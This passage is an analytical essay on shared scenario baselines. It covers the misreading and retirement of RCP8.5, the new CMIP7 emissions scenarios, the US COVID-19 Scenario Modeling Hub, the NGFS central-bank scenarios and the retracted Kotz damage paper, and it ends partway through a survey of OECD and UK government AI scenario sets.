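RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs whose modellers assumed no policy to cut emissions, so researchers who wanted climate model results for a world without climate policy had no alternative. The SSPs offered several such scenarios, but they arrived about five years later than planned, and by then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

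Riahi and colleagues helped start the misreading of RCP8.5 as the expected outcome without climate policy. In 2011 they described it as a "relatively conservative business as usual case", meaning one of many possible cases, and towards the high end. Riahi later told Hausfather that the paper should have been clearer about this.

The framework's division of labour probably made the misunderstanding more likely. Climate modellers needed only the greenhouse gas concentrations, so many of the people who ran RCP8.5 or used the results had little reason to read the paper that explained how unusual the scenario's assumed society was.

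### The argument over coal

*Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) examined 200 no-policy scenarios from 14 models in the IPCC's fifth assessment. The world produced about 150 exajoules of coal energy in 2016. The median scenario had 500 exajoules a year in 2100, and even the lowest had 200. All the models therefore projected growth in coal use, and RCP8.5 was an extreme case of it.

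Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced the scenarios' heavy use of coal to a 1997 theory that companies learn as they extract fuel, which lets them reach deposits that were previously too poor or too deep. With a century of steady learning, almost all the coal in the ground comes to count as usable, so coal is always available in the models when oil and gas become scarce. They found that nobody had tested this theory against evidence, and that forecasters had been overestimating future coal use since the 1970s. They concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a research priority or a benchmark for policy. In an earlier paper (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi 2016), they had also pointed out that baselines commonly assumed that people would burn many times more coal than current estimates of reserves.

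If all 14 models were based on the same untested theory, their agreement was weak evidence for a coal-heavy future. The intercomparisons also had shared errors, but in the coal projections the error lasted for decades.

The argument about reserves has limits, because reserves are only the deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that even their new, lower High scenario burns considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain, though less than the estimated total in the ground. They attribute dropping the old emissions levels to cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions. These later developments could only have made RCP8.5 less plausible over time, whereas a shortage of fossil fuel in the ground might have ruled it out from the start.

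In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that it became less plausible each year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Pielke and Ritchie were harsher in *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021), blaming the research community for letting the misuse spread and failing to correct it.

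Researchers who agree that the scenario should be dropped still disagree about whether it was ever plausible. Chris Smith, who co-authored the new scenario design, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since avoided it. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) write that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been very plausible, but that a doubling was.

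### What a high scenario is good for

Researchers had good reasons to run RCP8.5 as well as bad ones. Natural variation in the weather hides small changes in climate, so the effects of greenhouse gases are easier to see in a model with strong warming. Some dangers, such as crossing certain tipping points, may appear only at high temperatures. People who design dams and sea walls also want to know about severe but unlikely cases.

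High forcing could also come from the climate itself, for example if thawing Arctic ground released more carbon. Hausfather describes an experiment in which researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 and had them calculate the resulting concentrations. Forcing in 2100 rose from 8.5 to about 8.75 W/m². This supports the idea that feedbacks can add forcing, but an extra 0.25 W/m² is far too small to turn a middling emissions scenario into RCP8.5. Feedbacks that these models leave out could be larger.

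These reasons justify studying a high scenario, but not using it as the reference for measuring the effect of policy. Hausfather and colleagues, for example, expect about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Compared with RCP8.5, policy and cleaner technology appear to have avoided about 1.7°C. But the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's latest database average about 3.5°C, and compared with those the improvement is only about 0.7°C, less than half as much.

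Nobody can know the true baseline. The 0.7°C may be slightly too low, because modellers produced many of those scenarios after clean energy had started to get cheaper.

### The scenarios that replaced it

Climate modellers are running the new set of seven scenarios for CMIP7, the latest round of CMIP. The organisers released the emissions data on 1 September 2026. The figures below come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026).

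| Scenario | What happens | Society | CO₂ emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP5 | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP2 | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
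| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | SSP2 | 673 | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C, then large-scale carbon removal lowers it | SSP2 | 384 | 1.7°C |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | SSP1 | 310 | 1.6°C |

The range of warming in 2100 is now 1.6 to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C in the previous set. SSP5-8.5 emits about 7,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the High scenario emits about half as much over the same years. The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C, so the top of the range had changed little for two decades before this revision lowered it by more than a degree.

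Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the change in projected temperatures comes from the emissions and not from newer climate science. The full climate models may give somewhat different temperatures.

The bottom of the old range had also become outdated. In SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the earlier scenarios, emissions fell quickly from 2020, which did not happen. That scenario has only about 110 billion tonnes of emissions left from 2024 to 2100, after subtracting carbon removal, and the world would emit that much in less than three years at the current rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year.

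A narrower range of emissions doesn't rule out extreme warming. The High scenario's 3.3°C is a median, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. In the High scenario, warming continues after 2100, with about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

The designers also closed a gap in the old set, which paired the most extreme warming only with a rich society that could adapt easily. Modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 could produce similarly high emissions. The High scenario uses SSP3 because its poorer and more divided population would find it much harder to cope, which makes the scenario more useful for studying severe harm.

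### No more worlds without policy

None of the seven scenarios describes a world without climate policy. The Medium scenario serves as the benchmark instead. It includes policies governments were officially carrying out in 2025, but not pledges they had yet to back with policy. The High scenario assumes that governments weaken or abandon their policies, and Van Vuuren and colleagues say it is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

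A no-policy baseline made more sense when there was little climate policy to remove. Past policies have since changed the technology that everyone uses. Hausfather and colleagues give the example of solar panels, which became cheap partly because of American government research in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s, and later Chinese investment. If a modeller deletes today's subsidies from a scenario, the panels will still be cheap. To describe a world that never had climate policy, the modeller would have to guess what solar power would cost without decades of public support.

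A current-policy baseline is easier to define, but its cutoff date has to be updated. In the Medium scenario, a law that took effect in 2024 is part of the baseline, while an identical law from 2026 counts as an additional effort. When the organisers choose a later cutoff for the next round, the 2026 law will become part of the baseline too, and the measured benefit of climate policy will shrink even though the law's effect is the same. Anyone adding up policy effects from studies in different rounds will have to correct for this.

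The new scenarios still leave out damage from climate change, to avoid double counting. This makes the High scenario a little odd, because more than 3°C of warming does no harm to its economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept this, and say they judge the scenario plausible only on the assumption that there is no such damage.

### A scientific revision becomes a political story

On 16 May 2026, US President Donald Trump posted on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the committee, presumably the IPCC, had made no such admission. The IPCC doesn't produce the scenarios or decide when to retire them, and RCP8.5 was never a prediction. Several news outlets repeated Trump's claim or wrote that the IPCC had quietly changed its scenarios, although the scenarios' designers had held two rounds of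 review, one of them public.

Some of the confusion was understandable. Even *Eos*, a science magazine that covered the change carefully, attributed it to the IPCC in its headline, *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*.

RCP8.5 had been a political target for years. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term, Project 2025, proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic" scenarios based on it. A White House order in May 2025 listed the government's use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order said that presenting this worst-case scenario as likely was misleading, which is close to what Hausfather and Peters wrote in 2020. The 2026 post turned that reasonable criticism into a claim that the projections themselves had failed.

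When any field revises a shared baseline, the update can look like an admission of error. Years of calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" made this worse, because readers who had taken the scenario for a forecast could fairly conclude that the forecast had been wrong. Clearer labels from the beginning would probably have helped more than any later explanation.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

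The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000, did not say how likely any of its scenarios were. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely a dangerous outcome is, and that if the experts refuse to estimate it, people who know less will make their own guesses.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on SRES, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities from the natural sciences don't apply to societies, whose emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They also worried that experts' numerical estimates would have little support and would hide the uncertainty.

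Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the storylines themselves in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use...* (2008). People tend to find a vivid, detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Suppose a storyline has five details, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. The chance of the whole story is then

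$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. Readers who have a few vivid futures in mind also tend to overlook all the others, which makes them overconfident about the range of what could happen. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to spend less effort on detailed stories and more on estimating probabilities for ranges of outcomes.

RCP8.5 illustrates their point. It needs rapid population growth, slow technological progress and heavy coal use at the same time. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design of the new scenarios, told Hausfather in 2019 that emissions can get that high only through such a combination, while many different combinations lead to a forcing of 6 or 7 W/m². His argument implies that the higher outcome is less likely, though it doesn't give a probability.

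The attempts to estimate a probability support Grübler and Nakicenovic. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35%. The two questions are slightly different, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

The CMIP7 scenario designers still consider numerical probabilities too contested to give, but they make rough judgments of likelihood. They say the highest and lowest scenarios are probably less likely than those in between, since they asked for emissions "as high as plausible" and "as low as plausible", and they leave more exact estimates to later research. They also define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so when they called the old emissions levels implausible, they were judging the likelihood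 of those levels to be negligible.

Probabilities would have to apply to ranges of emissions, because the chance that emissions follow any one scenario exactly is practically zero. For instance, a meaningful question would be how likely the world is to emit more than 3,820 billion tonnes by 2100.

The history of RCP8.5 mostly supports Schneider. The designers gave no probabilities, and many users supplied a bad one of their own. But a published probability might not have prevented this, because the designers did report where RCP8.5 stood among other scenarios, and many users missed or ignored it. Far more people see a scenario's name than read the paper behind it. The new names are plainer, but users could easily mistake "Medium" for a forecast too, and Van Vuuren and colleagues already warn that it isn't meant as the most likely outcome.

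### Futures missing from the set

All these scenarios follow smooth lines, with no wars, financial crises or pandemics. Apart from the High scenario, they hardly consider governments reversing their policies. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, explain why this was defensible. Power plants and buildings last for decades, and the climate responds slowly to total greenhouse gas emissions. A crisis that cut carbon dioxide emissions by 5% for one year would prevent about 2 billion tonnes of emissions, less than 0.1% of the total in the Medium scenario. Even the COVID-19 pandemic had very little effect on the global climate.

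The same reasoning fails for solar radiation modification, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Temperatures would respond within a few years. If a war or political dispute interrupted the programme, the planet could warm rapidly, which could cause further conflict. The intervention might also change the society the SSP describes, for example by breaking up international cooperation or making governments less willing to cut emissions. Researchers therefore can't add it to a fixed SSP the way they add a carbon tax.

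By their argument, any shared baseline can use smooth pathways when the outcome depends on totals that build up slowly, but not when a single event can change the outcome and the society around it within a few years.

The five pathways also leave out a century in which the world economy stagnates or shrinks. Even in SSP3, the poorest of them, average income roughly doubles between 2010 and 2100. A world with a stagnant or shrinking economy would probably emit less, but its people would also have less money to protect themselves, so it's hard to guess whether climate change would do more or less harm.

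The latest revision moves a little in this direction. Hausfather reports that incomes in 2100 are 10% to 25% lower than before in most of the updated SSPs, and largely unchanged in SSP3 and SSP4. Over about 85 years, that reduction corresponds to growth only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year slower. Errors this small are well within the range of economists' disagreement, but they can add up to a noticeably different world.

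The SSPs do not include AI as a separate driver. In a 2024 commentary summarised by SEI, Carlsen and colleagues argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. They are describing a possibility, and the summary gives no estimate of how large the effects would be.

If AI only made the economy grow somewhat faster, incomes might still fall within the wide range that the five SSPs already cover. AI that replaced most human work would be harder to fit in, because the SSPs' economic projections depend heavily on how many people can work and how well educated they are. If output no longer depended on workers, a country could have a small, poorly educated workforce and a very large economy, which none of the five narratives describes. The update to the population and income figures doesn't change this, and none of the seven CMIP7 scenarios is built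 around AI either.

### Staying current or staying comparable

A scenario has to start from the present to be useful, so scenarios need regular updating. RealClimate (2026) lists the years when successive sets of scenarios switched from observations to projections: 1984 for the climate scientist James Hansen's early projections, then 2000, 2005, 2014 and now 2023. Modellers also kept the current set close to actual trends up to 2025, so its scenarios only begin to diverge in 2026, the year the climate runs began.

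Each update to the scenarios makes new studies harder to compare with old ones, which gives researchers a reason to keep using a scenario after it has become implausible. Researchers kept using RCP8.5 partly because it resembled the high scenarios of earlier generations, and they wanted to compare their results with previous work. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism in 2017, the same year the overview of the finished SSPs appeared with another scenario at 8.5 W/m². The designers took nine more years to replace it.

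One aim of the previous round was to make the new scenarios comparable with the old ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped this aim and did not try to match the earlier levels of forcing. They recommend tracking changes in the climate models with a separate set of standard experiments, such as raising carbon dioxide by 1% a year, which modellers repeat in every round. These experiments describe no real future, so they never go out of date. This seems the best solution climate researchers have found, because it lets the scenarios change as often as the world does. Hausfather's comparison of old and new scenarios in one simple model also helps and needs very little computing.

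A smaller problem with partial updates is that the SSPs kept their names when researchers revised the numbers, so "SSP2" alone could now refer to a world of about 9 billion people in 2100 or one of 9.9 billion. Two teams could therefore use different baselines while believing they had used the same one. Authors could prevent this by giving a version number.

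## Shared scenarios in epidemic modelling and financial supervision

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists completed sixteen rounds of shared scenarios in under two years. Climate researchers had needed about five years to get from their first scenario data to the final model runs. Central banks issue new climate scenarios every year or two, and supervisors can require the banks they oversee to use them. However, new variants of the virus made many of the epidemic scenarios outdated within months, and the central banks' scenarios relied on a faulty academic paper for more than a year.

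### How the Scenario Modeling Hub ran a round

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020, as the first vaccines arrived. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub already combined forecasts for the next four weeks, but health officials had to plan much further ahead, when the epidemic would depend on things nobody could forecast well, such as how many people would accept a vaccine. The new hub asked modellers to project what would happen under particular assumptions about those things. The main account of its performance is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023). People who ran the hub and built its models helped write the paper, so it is a self-assessment, though a fairly frank one.

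Each round started with questions from federal and state health officials. The coordinators turned these into scenarios, nearly always four, by choosing two factors and giving each two values. For example, vaccine coverage might reach 70% or 80%, and a new variant might spread slightly or much faster than the old one. The four combinations became scenarios A to D. For uncertain factors, the coordinators tried to pick values that the actual value would fall between. They then refined the scenarios with the modelling teams.

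Between four and nine teams took part in each round, and thirteen took part in at least one. Each team fitted its own model to recent data and projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks, for the country and for individual states. The coordinators checked the results, combined them, agreed on the main messages with the teams and published a report. The time from final scenarios to publication averaged five weeks and ranged from two to ten.

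The teams supplied probabilities, and there is more than one way to average those. The hub used a method called the linear opinion pool:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of models and $F_i(x)$ is the probability model $i$ gives that admissions will be no higher than $x$. Suppose one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a week and another projects 5,000 to 6,000. The pool puts half the probability in each range. The main alternative, the Vincent average, averages the ends of the ranges and gives 3,000 to 4,000, a range to which neither model gives any probability. Pooling keeps the disagreement between models visible. From the fourth round on, the hub also left out the highest and lowest values before averaging, which limits the influence of any one outlying model.

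### How long the assumptions held

The hub published 14 of its 16 rounds. The other two were a practice round and one that the Omicron variant made obsolete before its release. Howerton and colleagues later compared the assumptions in the published rounds with what had happened. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 factors, and for 14 of those the true value fell between the two assumed values.

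All five misses concerned vaccine uptake. Assumptions about the virus, such as how easily a known variant spread or how quickly immunity faded, were much more accurate. The evaluators had no data good enough to check the assumptions about restrictions such as distancing rules. Shared AI pathways that include regulation may have the same problem, because "strict enforcement" is easier to write into a scenario than to measure afterwards.

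The bigger difficulty was variants that nobody had included. They caused major departures from the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds. On average, an unexpected variant became dominant 22 weeks into the projection period (the median was 16 weeks). Because scenarios could become outdated so quickly, even five weeks of preparation was a serious delay, and scenarios made at the pace of a climate round would have been out of date before anyone could run them.

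After Omicron, the coordinators began to include an unspecified hypothetical variant that could partly escape existing immunity. None of those later rounds went out of date in the same way. This is a sensible way to plan for surprises, but it also makes a scenario harder to contradict. The evaluators judged these assumptions consistent with events, but also listed them among those they could not assess.

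### How good the projections were

A projection can be inaccurate because the scenario was wrong or because the model was. To separate these two sources of error, Howerton and colleagues scored the models mainly on the scenarios and weeks whose assumptions came closest to what happened, which made up 31% of the total.

Combining the models greatly improved coverage. Across all rounds and places, the combined projection's 95% intervals contained the actual number of hospital admissions 80% of the time, compared with 42% for the median individual model. The figures for cases and deaths were almost the same. But 95% intervals should miss only 5% of the time, and the combined projection's missed about four times as often. The paper's abstract describes coverage as "near target levels", which seems generous for these overall figures.

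The evaluators also used an error score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide intervals. On this score the combined projection came first in 19 of 42 comparisons (three for each round) and in the top three in 39. They then set it against two simpler alternatives:

| Error of the combined projection, compared with | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that assumes current levels continue | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
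| The Forecast Hub's forecasts from four weeks earlier | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

The hub did worse than the four-week forecasts, but this is not a serious failing, since the forecasters usually had much more recent data. But the hub also had an advantage, because it was judged on the scenarios that turned out closest to the truth.

The projections were weakest at turning points. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning, the middle projection showed a rise only 24% of the time and a fall 23% of the time.

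Correct assumptions did not guarantee a good result either. Two rounds in 2021 used a realistic range for how easily the Delta variant spread, but the teams still misjudged the timing and size of the wave, and the hub's scores were the worst of any period. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The projections were very good over three months in the first Omicron rounds, when the coordinators had early data from South Africa.

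Round 13 is closer to the harmonisation problem that the energy and farming modellers had. The teams shared assumptions about how long immunity lasts on average and how low it eventually falls, but they filled in the exact course of the decline differently. Some models were very sensitive to that course, so the results varied widely despite the shared assumptions.

The most policy-relevant use of the hub is also the hardest to evaluate. Two rounds in 2022 informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages that September. Such a decision depends on the difference between a scenario with boosters and one without, and nobody can observe both. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this use. Their results are good evidence that teams can turn shared scenarios into projections within weeks and that combining models improves them, but weaker evidence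 that the hub estimated the effect of a policy correctly. The results also can't show how much the shared assumptions helped, because the evaluation didn't compare these projections with a set in which each team chose its own assumptions.

### Later rounds and other diseases

The hub continued after the emergency and lengthened some of its projections. A round released in June 2023 had six scenarios and covered two years, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report. In 2024 the Scenario Modeling Hub (2024) again ran six scenarios, with nine teams making projections for 52 weeks. The scenarios varied in how fast the virus escaped immunity and who took the boosters.

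It also ran scenarios for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is most dangerous to infants and older people. Slides by Lessler, one of the evaluation's senior authors, list 25 rounds across the three diseases. The influenza scenarios varied the dominant subtype, existing immunity and vaccine coverage, while the RSV scenarios varied the uptake of new preventive products. The method was easy to apply to new diseases because the teams could replace the two factors and keep the rest of the procedure.

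Europe's hub, RespiCompass, runs on a slower, yearly cycle, which suits diseases that return every winter. Its teams submitted influenza and COVID-19 projections in early September 2024 for the season through May 2025, and the hub has since completed its *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*.

Work on the influenza projections also offers a way around the argument over probabilities. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* takes the American projections for two winters and keeps the individual model runs that best fit the hospital data as they come in. This improved accuracy and gave each scenario a probability that changed during the season, so the designers didn't have to agree on probabilities beforehand. Climate researchers could hardly do this for 2100, but the method might suit a scenario that runs for only a year or two.

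### Climate scenarios for central banks

A central bank may want to know how many loans would go bad if governments suddenly imposed a heavy carbon tax, or if a warmer climate held back economic growth. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and supervisors founded in 2017, publishes common scenarios for such questions. It had 147 members in December 2025 (NGFS, 2025), though the US Federal Reserve left that January.

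*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fifth set works. Every scenario starts from the population and GDP of SSP2. Three integrated assessment models then calculate energy use, emissions and carbon prices under seven policy stories, from no new climate policies to net-zero emissions by 2050. The simple climate model MAGICC converts the emissions into temperatures, and a damage function estimates how much the changing climate reduces GDP. Finally, the economic model NiGEM estimates the effects on national economies.

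Researchers at five institutes do this work, including IIASA and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The ClimateWorks Foundation, a charitable funder, has paid for it through grants, according to the NGFS's technical documentation. Most of the pieces already existed, which largely explains how the first set could appear in 2020, less than three years after the network's founding. *NGFS Climate Scenarios Database* (Bertram, Hilaire and colleagues, 2020) documents that set. The second followed in June 2021, and the fifth, Phase V, came out in November 2024. Updates now follow a two-year cycle, according to PIK's *NGFS VI*. The sixth set is due by the end of 2026, but it wasn't among the latest publications the NGFS listed in late October.

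Frequent updates make analyses harder to compare over time. *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?* measures how much the same scenario changes from one set to the next. Five years ahead, these changes were larger than the differences between scenarios for 85% of the variables, and by 2050 they were still larger for nearly half. A bank that repeats its analysis with a newer set could easily mistake a model update for a change in its own risks.

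The NGFS can't make anyone use its scenarios. It describes them as a tool, accepts no liability for them and leaves banks responsible for their own risk management. Any requirement to use them comes from national supervisors, who can include them in exercises that their banks have to complete. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, an article by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and authorities in Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan among the users. It also warns that relying on shared models may create blind spots.

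### The Kotz paper and the data from Uzbekistan

On 17 April 2024, *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of PIK. They estimated that climate change would lower average incomes by 19% within 26 years, compared with a world without it. Previous work had mostly used national average temperatures. Kotz and colleagues used data for smaller regions, added rainfall and temperature swings, and allowed a bad year to slow growth for up to a decade.

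Seven months later, the NGFS built the new damage function into Phase V. Projected losses from gradual climate change rose by a factor of two to four. Across the scenarios, the projected total loss of world GDP in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15% (NGFS, 2024). The underlying change was bigger than these figures show, because the NGFS had also replaced the pessimistic settings of earlier sets with median ones. It did publish a wide uncertainty range and a list of what the estimate left out.

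Two critiques appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang had removed one country at a time from the data and recalculated the result. Most removals made little difference, the Daily Herald reports. But removing Uzbekistan cut the projected losses from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to The Times of Central Asia.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the data showed an enormous jump between 1999 and 2000. The statistical method treated the jump as real economic change to be explained by the weather.

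Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, raised a separate problem that correcting the Uzbekistan data would not solve. Kotz and colleagues had understated their uncertainty because they did not properly account for how regions of one country tend to boom and slump together. Such regions provide less evidence than the same number of unconnected places. In a simple case, ten regions whose growth rates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information about average growth as two independent regions would.

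The Potsdam researchers corrected the data and changed their method. Their central estimate moved only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still didn't account for strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. *Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they take full responsibility and say they will submit a new version. The size of the damage is still in dispute, and the retraction doesn't show that it is small.

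The NGFS had put a notice on its website in August. In one version, it wrote that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results", which was true of the central estimate but not of the uncertainty. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS asked users to "be aware" of the news and promised an updated method in the next set of scenarios, along with a new independent scientific advisory committee. It left the Phase V estimates in place.

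Roger Pielke Jr., writing for the American think tank AEI (2025), objected that users should simply ignore the affected results. He has a point, at least about the damage estimates. The NGFS could have sent users back to the previous set, which didn't depend on the paper. That would have been awkward, since the NGFS thought the older method more likely to underestimate losses, but it was at least still supported by a published paper.

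### How far the error spread

The faulty figures covered five years in one country, but they affected a global damage function, then the GDP losses in Phase V, and then any bank or supervisor that used those losses. The paper was also used outside finance. Retraction Watch counted 168 academic citations, and The Times of Central Asia reports that US government agencies and the World Bank used its projections.

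Using three integrated assessment models did not guard against the error, because their loss estimates all relied on the same damage function, even though they represented energy and investment differently. Two banks that compared their results would have found reassuring agreement for the same reason. The critics had to examine the data behind the damage function to find the problem, and anyone with the dataset could have run the same test before Phase V came out. The projected loss for 2100 was also a warning sign, because it was about three times as large as those in similar earlier studies.

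The NGFS's modular design did limit how many outputs the paper affected. Because the damage function was a separate step, Ju and colleagues could list exactly which outputs depended on it. Those were the economic model's results for physical damage (alone or combined with the costs of climate policy), one set of runs in which damage feeds back into the energy system, and the GDP figures calculated directly from the function. The rest of Phase V and the short-term scenarios didn't use the paper, so a bank that had looked only at carbon prices had nothing to redo.

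A common input also makes it easier to warn users about a problem. If every bank had picked its own damage estimate, fewer would have used this one, but nobody could have identified those banks or warned them all at once. The NGFS could warn everyone through one website, but its scenario set had no second estimate to fall back on. It had already plotted the old and new damage functions side by side when it launched Phase V, so publishing full results for both would probably not have been much harder, and users would have seen how much the results depended on the choice.

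### Speed, cost and correction

| | Scenario Modeling Hub | NGFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New scenarios | Sixteen rounds in under two years | Five sets from 2020 to 2024, now one every two years |
| Period covered | Mostly 3 to 12 months | To 2100 |
| Work needed | Coordinators and 4 to 9 teams each round | Five research institutes, with grants |
| Power to compel users | None | None of its own, but supervisors can require use |
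| How problems came to light | New variants and weekly health data | Outside researchers reanalysed a source |
| Response | Cancel the round or start another | Warn users and change the next set |

The hub and the NGFS are hard to compare by cost because both mostly require skilled people's time. The hub needed work from its teams every few weeks or months, with frequent meetings in between. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes common software that epidemiologists have since built for this kind of project, so that each new hub doesn't have to write its own code to process, combine and score results. The NGFS needs work less often, but it runs a longer chain of larger models.

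The hub had no authority and gained influence by answering questions that officials had asked. The CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes how the US public health agency submits its own models to the hub and uses them in its seasonal outlooks. Official backing spreads the NGFS scenarios much further than the hub's, but it also makes their errors harder to avoid. A modelling team that distrusted one of the hub's assumptions could skip a round, but a bank can't easily decline its supervisor's exercise.

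Faster updates would not have kept the Kotz estimate out of the NGFS scenarios, and might have brought it in sooner, because the NGFS adopted it before other researchers had published their criticisms. Speed helped the hub because its main problem was that conditions kept changing, and new data on variants and hospital admissions showed those changes. A bank can't check a projected GDP loss for 2050 against the actual outcome for decades. The mistake was found only because other economists examined the data, about nine months after Phase V appeared, and the replacement is planned for about two years after the original.

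Both groups also built on existing work. The NGFS had the SSPs, three established energy models and an economic model. The hub drew on epidemic models that some teams were already using for short-term forecasts, and on official counts of cases, admissions and deaths. AI risk researchers could copy the hub's five-week routine more easily than they could find an equivalent for those counts. The hub's evaluation depended on the counts and stops on 10 March 2023, partway through the last rounds, because the source of the official figures shut down.

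## The AI scenario sets that already exist

Governments and think tanks have published sets of AI scenarios for others to use. Three sets come close to a shared baseline: those from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy; the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science); and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. All three cover roughly the years to 2030, range from a slowdown to AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and give no probabilities. They differ greatly in how much they specify, and by December 2026 AI had already advanced beyond part of the slowest scenario in each.

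### The OECD's four speeds of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four OECD scenarios based on evidence available up to October 2025. In Progress Stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 are about as capable as those of 2025. In Progress Slows, they can handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In Progress Continues, they can carry out many digital projects that would take a person about a month. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities.

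Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and robotic intelligence, where 5 is roughly human level. The AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. Those scores stay the same in Progress Stalls. In Progress Accelerates, seven rise to 5 and the two for physical skills rise to 4.

Because AI may improve unevenly, every scenario also has two variants. One variant of Progress Continues, Forgetful AI, has a weak memory, which lowers its scores for knowledge, problem solving and social interaction by one point each. Another, Digital-Only AI, keeps all the thinking skills but is worse at vision and physical work. Researchers could use these variants to test whether a result depends on a particular ability.

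Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, then had a larger group review the scenarios. The interviewees mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

The OECD set specifies little about deployment and almost nothing about policy. Progress could stall because current methods reach their limits, because investors lose interest, or because governments hold it back, deliberately or not. Someone estimating the effect of a cap on training runs would need to know which of these is the cause. The cap would change little if the methods have reached their limits, and it may already be part of the baseline if governments have restricted development.

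### How the UK went from 32 futures to five

GO-Science developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in the run-up to the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the government only published them in April 2025. With help from more than 70 experts, the team chose five factors that seemed important and uncertain: what AI can do, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations.

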